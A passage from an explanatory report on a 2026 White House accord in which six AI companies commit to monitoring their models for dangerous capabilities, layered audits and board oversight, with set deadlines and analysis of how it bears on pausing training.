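The US government had already chosen a lighter approach. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports that Zuckerberg suggested an accord to Trump at the state dinner for Xi in September and then drafted it. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

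The accord has four layers, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

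On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance.

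None of these milestones limits how fast a company develops its models, so the accord does not directly reduce the disadvantage of stopping first.

It could still make a later slowdown easier. Rivals can see whether a company has hired an auditor by the agreed date, but they could see less of OpenAI's pauses while those were under way. All six companies have the same deadlines, so none has to go first. An auditor who already knows a company's training systems could also check a limit on speed much sooner than one starting from nothing. But Chinese developers have not signed, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty.

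Anthropic plans to start its delayed pretraining run in the same month as the second deadline. It says it will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't good enough by then. The accord doesn't give the auditor or the board committee the power to make that decision. If rivals have kept training, a further delay will hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did.
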